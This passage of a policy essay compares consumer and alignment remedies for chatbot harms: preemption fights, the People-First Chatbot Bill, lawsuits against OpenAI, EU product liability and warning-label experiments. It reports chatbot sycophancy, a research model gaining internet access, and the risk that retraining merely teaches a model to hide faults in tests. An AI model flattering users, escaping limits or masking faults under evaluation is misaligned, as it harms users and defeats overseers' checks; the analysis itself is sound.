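Only the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact looks like distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third experiment. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

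The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But they mainly measured ratings, and a person can rate two problems nine out of ten each, while a legislature has to divide limited debating time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly replies that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

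*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a response from the existential-risk side, objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" but accepts the finding. It treats the finding as an example of a general rule that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry more about others. The gains in the table's first two rows fit that rule, although only the gain of 0.18 was clearly significant.

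Evidence about institutions would have to come from budgets, staff and legislative time. If spending on consumer enforcement had fallen in agencies that took up catastrophic risk but not in similar agencies that didn't, the critics would have a strong case. Neglect can have other causes, though. *Brainrot* (2026) points to regulation, commercial incentives and the difficulty of identifying harm to people's minds as reasons companies and academics have overlooked addiction and the loss of skills. A company that profits from compulsive use has a reason to overlook addiction even if it never considers the risk of extinction.

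### Joint campaigns

People who fear a catastrophe also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization. They reviewed the evidence and tested messages with 1,063 people, and found that concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health.

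Several safety groups now campaign on such subjects. In January 2026 EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay published a model bill for state legislatures that would classify chatbots as products and hold their makers liable for injuries. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, was among more than 70 organizations that endorsed it, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). The Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, particularly praised the liability rules.

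In November, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) called on Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies, requiring them to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. Its evidence included Common Sense Media's finding that ChatGPT for Teens was an "unacceptable risk". The group also warns senators about existential risk, but here it relied on a consumer test of whether a chatbot names a crisis hotline.

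Neither the Alliance nor Americans for Responsible Innovation is a technical research organization, so their support for consumer bills is weak evidence of alignment researchers' views. The September letter to the Senate is better evidence. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media signed it together with FAR.AI, which does technical safety research, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed as an individual. The signatories warn of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and ask for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations. Consumer organizations rarely raise loss of control in their best-known reports, but at least three of them have now signed a warning about it.

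The largest joint effort has been against federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In May 2025, the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter from civil-rights, consumer and technology groups, opposed a House budget bill's ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 that July, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. When supporters tried to attach a similar ban to a defense bill, more than 250 organizations objected, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*.

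This issue unites the groups because a broad federal ban on state AI laws could remove both the laws states have passed on chatbots and children and those on the most advanced models. The groups can oppose a ban together without agreeing on which state laws matter most, but they would have to address that question in writing a national law to replace them.

### Where the groups split

That question came up in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and for three years it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models.

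The Alliance for Secure AI and the Consumer Federation of America both opposed the draft bill's preemption of state laws, but they differed over how much credit to give the bill. The Alliance praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), though Steinhauser objected that existing state laws did far more for child safety and consumer protection. The Consumer Federation joined more than 130 groups in asking Congress to reject the bill, as Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) reports. In their letter, which Check My Ads published, the groups predicted that companies would claim almost any state AI law regulates "development", and that states with small budgets would give up rather than fight them in court. They conceded that some of the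 draft's proposals deserved consideration without the preemption.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising it, although that version would still have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill left state protections for minors in place. The signers of the September letter asked for more, including the right of states to go beyond federal rules. In November Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the questions of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" and whether EPIC would be satisfied with the answer.

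The consumer groups that did not sign the September letter include the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and US PIRG, though they may not have been asked. *Humanity in the Age of AI* treats talk of existential risk as a distraction from corporate power. An organization that shared this view could support every demand in the letter and still refuse to sign it because of its opening paragraphs.

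A harder test would be an offer of strong rules for the most advanced models in return for overriding state consumer laws. Whistleblower advocates have already rejected a similar trade. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they supported a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers but refused to accept preemption of state laws in return, because employees would have few violations left to report without those laws.

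## Remedies: liability and redress, or retraining and oversight

Much of the fight over preemption is about remedies, because a federal law that overrode state rules could take away a family's right to sue or an attorney general's power to seek penalties. A remedy for AI harm can compensate the injured, deter the company, inform users or change the AI system. Consumer organizations focus mostly on compensation, deterrence and information, while alignment researchers mainly try to change the system.

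| Remedy | Compensates | Deters | Informs users | Changes the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for an injured user | Yes | Yes, if the company expects to pay | Sometimes, through evidence in court | Only if the company chooses to |
| Penalty paid to the state | Rarely | Yes | A little | Only if the company chooses to |
| Court order | Rarely | Somewhat | Sometimes | Yes |
| Notice or warning label | No | No | Yes | No |
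| Published rules of behavior | No | A little | Yes | Only if training follows them |
| Retraining | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pause in development | No | No | Sometimes | It gives time to do so |

### The People-First Chatbot Bill

The model bill that the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay published in January 2026 includes most of the legal remedies in the table. It covers users of all ages and nearly every kind of chatbot, from companion bots to customer service bots.

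Section 7 of *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) makes chatbots products in product-liability suits, a question US courts are still working out. It also makes a provider liable for any injury it caused a user through the chatbot, even if it took all reasonable care. The June revision compares chatbots to a charger that starts a fire. But the maker of a charger is normally liable only if the charger was defective, and this clause does not mention a defect. Under the same rule, a kitchen knife maker would be liable to everyone who cut a finger with one of its knives. A court might read a defect requirement into the clause. It would also have to decide what counts as an "injury", which the bill does not define.

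To see what would change if a company were liable even when it had not been careless, suppose a chatbot injures 100 users a year, each injury costs $1 million, and a filter would prevent half of the injuries.

| | Filter costs $40 million | Filter costs $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Would a careful company install it to save $50 million? | Yes | No |
| Injuries that remain | 50 | 100 |
| Damages if users must prove carelessness | $0 | $0 |
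| Damages if care is no defense | $50 million | $100 million |

If courts can judge carelessness accurately, the company makes the same decision about the filter under either rule. The main difference is who pays for the remaining injuries. Strict liability has a further advantage when courts judge badly, because it gives the company a reason to look for safeguards that no judge would have thought of.

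The sections on chat data would affect companies' ordinary business more than the liability clause would. A provider could not use a conversation to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, even if the user consented. This would seem to forbid even ChatGPT's default practice of matching ads to the current conversation, such as showing a mattress ad to someone who has just asked about mattresses. OpenAI could still show every user the same ad. Training on minors' chats would be illegal, and training on adults' chats would require their clear consent. Providers could not sell chat logs or, in the June version, keep them for more than five years.

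The bill's definition of "training" excludes testing for risks to users and adjustments that address those risks. So a company could use adults' conversations to find and correct a dangerous tendency without asking each person for permission. This is an important concession to the work alignment researchers do.

Several of the honesty rules respond to the therapist characters described earlier. A chatbot could not imply that its output is equivalent to a licensed professional's, or that a conversation is confidential. The provider would have to tell users that they are talking to a machine before the first answer, every hour after that, and whenever someone asks. The notice would have to be at least as large as the largest text on the interface.

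The January version, also by Winters and colleagues, required providers to assess risks to users every month, mitigate those risks under rules that the attorney general would write, and publish information about the chatbot every month. The June version drops the monthly interval for assessments and requires publication at least quarterly. It lists the dangers more precisely: death, attempted suicide, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use. Providers would have to disable features that create an unreasonable risk of these harms for minors. But the June version no longer explicitly requires providers to mitigate risks to adults, which fits poorly with its stated aim of protecting everyone.

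Users could sue over violations of the privacy and honesty rules and recover their actual losses or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is $5,000 for each privacy violation but $5,000 in total for all violations of the honesty rules. A company that trained on a million adults' chats without consent could owe $5 billion. Someone whose therapist character falsely claimed to be licensed forty times would get $5,000, unless their actual losses were greater. Only public officials could enforce the risk-assessment section.

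The bill also declares that a violation of the privacy or honesty rules is itself an injury to the user, so that judges could not dismiss a case because the user had lost no money. This would help mainly in state courts, because federal courts require a concrete injury, and the US Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that even Congress cannot create one just by declaring that it exists.

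### The industry's objections

NetChoice (2026), a trade association, opposed an Illinois bill that copies the liability section. It argued that strict liability suits a brake pad, which stays the same after manufacture and fails in predictable ways, but not a chatbot, whose answers depend on the user and whose model keeps changing. Because a company cannot foresee every failure, NetChoice argued, liability should depend on whether the company was careless or dishonest, which existing negligence and fraud laws already cover.

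Unpredictability is a weak argument for making users bear the loss, because they are even less able than the company to predict the chatbot's answer. The company can also test the model, limit what it does, buy insurance or delay the release. NetChoice has a stronger argument about causation, because the bill gives a court little guidance on whether the company "caused" an injury when the user ignored a warning, misused the chatbot or was already seriously ill.

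NetChoice also objects that the definition of a chatbot is broad enough to include search results and a navigation app's spoken directions. The federal version of the bill partly addresses this by excluding software that gives only limited replies and cannot respond outside a narrow purpose.

*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

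### Progress in the states and Congress

By July 2026, legislators had introduced versions of the model bill in Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). LegiScan's *VT H0784* (2026) records that Vermont's bill died in committee. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists the technology groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress and a property insurers' association as opponents of that state's bill. The Illinois House sent its bill back to the Rules Committee in March, as the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) shows, although supporters and opponents were still testifying about it in May.

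New Jersey's version, which is more recent, would generally limit chat storage to two years and add civil penalties of $5,000 per violation. An Assembly committee approved it on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and in mid-November it was before the Appropriations Committee, according to Giella (2026) in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. It still needs approval from both chambers and the governor.

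These bills are a small part of the total. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. The forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) found that most would have the attorney general enforce them, while fewer would let individuals sue.

U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), which Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced on 9 July, restores monthly assessments and raises the sums that users could claim. A company that failed to disable a dangerous feature for a minor would owe at least $50,000 on top of actual losses. The minimum would be $100,000 if the child became dependent on the chatbot or used it compulsively, and $250,000 for a death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency. A court could multiply the award by up to five for deliberate violations. The bill expressly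 protects state laws and lawsuits already under way, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026), so it would avoid the trade that divided the coalitions over preemption. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9619 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) lists it as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with only Democratic support. It will lapse in January 2027 if this Congress does not pass it.

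### Lawsuits under existing law

Families have already sought redress under existing law. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits by families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York over deaths and injuries of young people who had used Character.AI's chatbots. A settlement compensates a family without years of litigation, but these settlements ended the cases before a jury could decide whether the app was defective, so they set no precedent for the next family. The suits may still have had some deterrent effect. In November 2025, while they were pending, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and journalists were also pressing the company at the time, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

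In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine seek both damages and changes to ChatGPT. They sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following months of conversations with the chatbot. They claim that its design was defective and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users. The changes they requested include age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the suit began.

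More people have since sued. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes David Rosenthal's claim that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. On the same day in October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three other suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

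People who never used the chatbot have a harder time getting redress. In a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The People-First Bill's clause on liability despite reasonable care covers only injuries to "a user", so a bystander would have to rely on ordinary product liability.

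States can sue without identifying a person whose injury they can fully explain. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. This is a consumer-law version of the complaint about sycophancy, and it adds the allegation that OpenAI intended the result. OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

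The states want damages, penalties and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. The sums could be large: *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. Money paid to a state treasury may deter a company as effectively as damages do, but it does not compensate injured users.

### The European Union's product-liability rules

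The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured Europeans a claim much like the one American families are trying to establish. It covers AI systems even when they run on the company's own servers. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove that the company was careless.

The directive still applies from 9 December 2026, because the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the AI Act does not change that date. Member states must pass national laws to implement it by the same day. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law to fit it as far as they can. Chatbots released before that date stay under the old rules until the company substantially modifies them. This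 exception should soon matter little, since companies replace their models every few months.

The directive covers psychological injury only if it is medically recognized. A user diagnosed with psychosis or depression could therefore claim compensation if a chatbot caused the condition, but a user who was only upset could not. Loss of privacy, discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify by themselves, so a buyer whose shopping agent chose the more expensive headphones could not claim under the directive.

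Companies may argue that bad advice is information, which is not a product according to the directive's preamble. An Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old rules, that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot user could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the advice, not in the advice itself. This is a good reply because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, composes a new answer for each user, but courts have yet to rule on it.

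The directive's rules on evidence may matter as much as its definition of a product. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. In most countries, a company can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Published alignment research makes that defense harder, since a company would struggle to argue that sycophancy was undiscoverable when researchers had been measuring it for years.

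### Whether warning labels work

Notices and labels are popular with legislators because they are cheap and leave the choice to the user. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested them on 2,610 people, who each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, was told to treat the user's conduct as justified. One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The plainest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third added that this can damage relationships and well-being.

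The table gives each label's effect compared with no label, in standard deviations. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | "AI, not human" | Sycophancy warning | Warning with effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its apparent objectivity | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
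| Likelihood of using it again | No clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, but none of the labels clearly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that people can learn that a chatbot flatters everyone and still believe what it tells them about themselves.

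The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect that would matter. For willingness to repair, the data rule out a benefit of that size from the plain notice and the longest warning, but not from the sycophancy warning. For participants' belief that they were right, the data do not clearly rule it out for any label. Even such a benefit would be modest. In Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment, sycophancy raised that belief by 1.03 points. If the standard deviation of answers is about 1.5 points, the largest plausible effect here, 0.20 standard deviations, would undo about 0.3 points of that increase.

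The experiment lasted one short conversation and measured people's intentions to apologize rather than actual apologies. It also did not test the People-First Bill's hourly notice, which is meant for people who talk for hours and may lose sight of what they are talking to. Still, it suggests that such a notice will do little about flattery, because the plain banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. A warning about the particular answer on the screen may work better, since warnings of that kind led people to follow fewer steered recommendations in the trip-planning experiment described earlier.

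Even if a label fails to protect users, the company can cite it in an ordinary product-liability case as evidence that it warned them, which makes a failure-to-warn claim harder to win. Legislators who require a label should therefore state in the law that displaying it is not a defense.

### Retraining, rules and pauses

Retraining a model, or going back to an earlier one, can reach every user almost at once. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, far faster than a court could have ordered it to. Its October 2025 update to GPT-5 also reduced bad answers about suicide and self-harm, at least on a test that OpenAI designed and graded itself. But neither change helped people who had already acted on a bad answer.

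Published rules of behavior let outsiders compare what a model does with what its maker says it should do. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI reorganized its rules, called the Model Spec, on 29 October around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within limits that OpenAI sets. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style because, it says, more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

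This may well produce better answers in situations that no rule anticipated. It also makes the document less useful to someone with a complaint. A tester can check whether a chatbot followed a rule to give a crisis hotline, but reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer showed "care". The Raines have already used specific rules in their lawsuit. Their amended complaint alleges that OpenAI weakened its published guidance on suicide in the year before Adam died, which they could not have alleged if the guidance had been secret.

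Testing before release can prevent an injury altogether, but only if someone thinks to look for the fault, and OpenAI failed to look for sycophancy in GPT-4o. The People-First Bill would have attorneys general, rather than the companies themselves, choose what companies measure, but this would not remove the proxy problem.

A developer can pause its work while it looks for a fault. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These precautions address the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI itself decided when to pause, what had to change and when it was safe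 to resume. Outside evaluators have more access to the companies than they once did, but they cannot order a company to stop.

### Harm that money cannot repair

Damages for a death are a poor substitute for preventing it. Liability can still save lives if a company takes precautions because it expects to pay, but this incentive is too weak when the possible damages exceed what the company could pay.

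Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that eliminates the danger costs $700 million.

| | Expected loss without the precaution | Is the precaution worth $700 million? |
|---|---|---|
| For society | 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion | Yes |
| For the company | 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million | No |

The company cannot lose more than it has, so strict liability gives it too little reason to be careful. If the disaster happened, its victims could recover at most half of their losses, and a court might not be functioning well enough to award anything. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution. When a system causes a smaller injury that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive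 damages for the risk the company took. The Hugging Face attack might be such a case. Weil also favored compulsory insurance. Both ideas require someone to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and an insurer may refuse.

Rules that apply before release or during training are better suited to dangers of this size than liability is. That is not a reason to replace liability for ordinary injuries, because a company's good plan for preventing a pandemic does not help a teenager harmed by its chatbot.

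### Where one remedy depends on the other

Courts need technical evidence to decide what a company should have done. A claim of defective design usually turns on whether a safer alternative was feasible, which can be hard to judge. One of the Raines' requests, that the chatbot automatically end conversations about self-harm, is an example. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are in a suicidal crisis, and a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people in crisis and about 10,000 who are not. If the chatbot ended every flagged conversation, it would cut off about seven people by mistake for each one in danger, and might leave the person in danger alone. Offering a hotline instead would barely inconvenience the wrongly flagged users. A detector can therefore be accurate enough for one safeguard but not another, and a judge needs its error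 rates to decide whether a given safeguard is reasonable.

A company's own improvements can supply this evidence. US federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, because that might discourage companies from making repairs. The plaintiff can use it to prove that the repair was feasible if the company denies it. California allows such evidence in strict-liability cases. A company that retrains its chatbot after a death in California may therefore help the family's case, but it risks another death and punitive damages if it leaves the fault in place.

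Technical remedies, in turn, depend on the law. A court order can make a voluntary safeguard permanent, and disclosure in a lawsuit can show whether a company followed its published rules. Courts and regulators can also order changes to the model itself. In 2021 the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models that it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes a state measure on AI that offers emotional support, under which courts could order a model shut down or retrained. If a judge orders retraining, only people with access to the model can establish whether it removed the fault or merely trained the model not to show it during testing.

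Some of the October suits go furthest in this direction, asking courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, Xinhua reports. Many alignment researchers would welcome this remedy, which consumer-protection officials are now requesting. But a judge who granted it would have to decide what counts as a demonstration, and researchers do not yet have a test that could establish alignment. Until they do, the order would amount to an open-ended pause. A company could challenge it as impossible to satisfy, and a state could respond that a pause was the purpose of its request.
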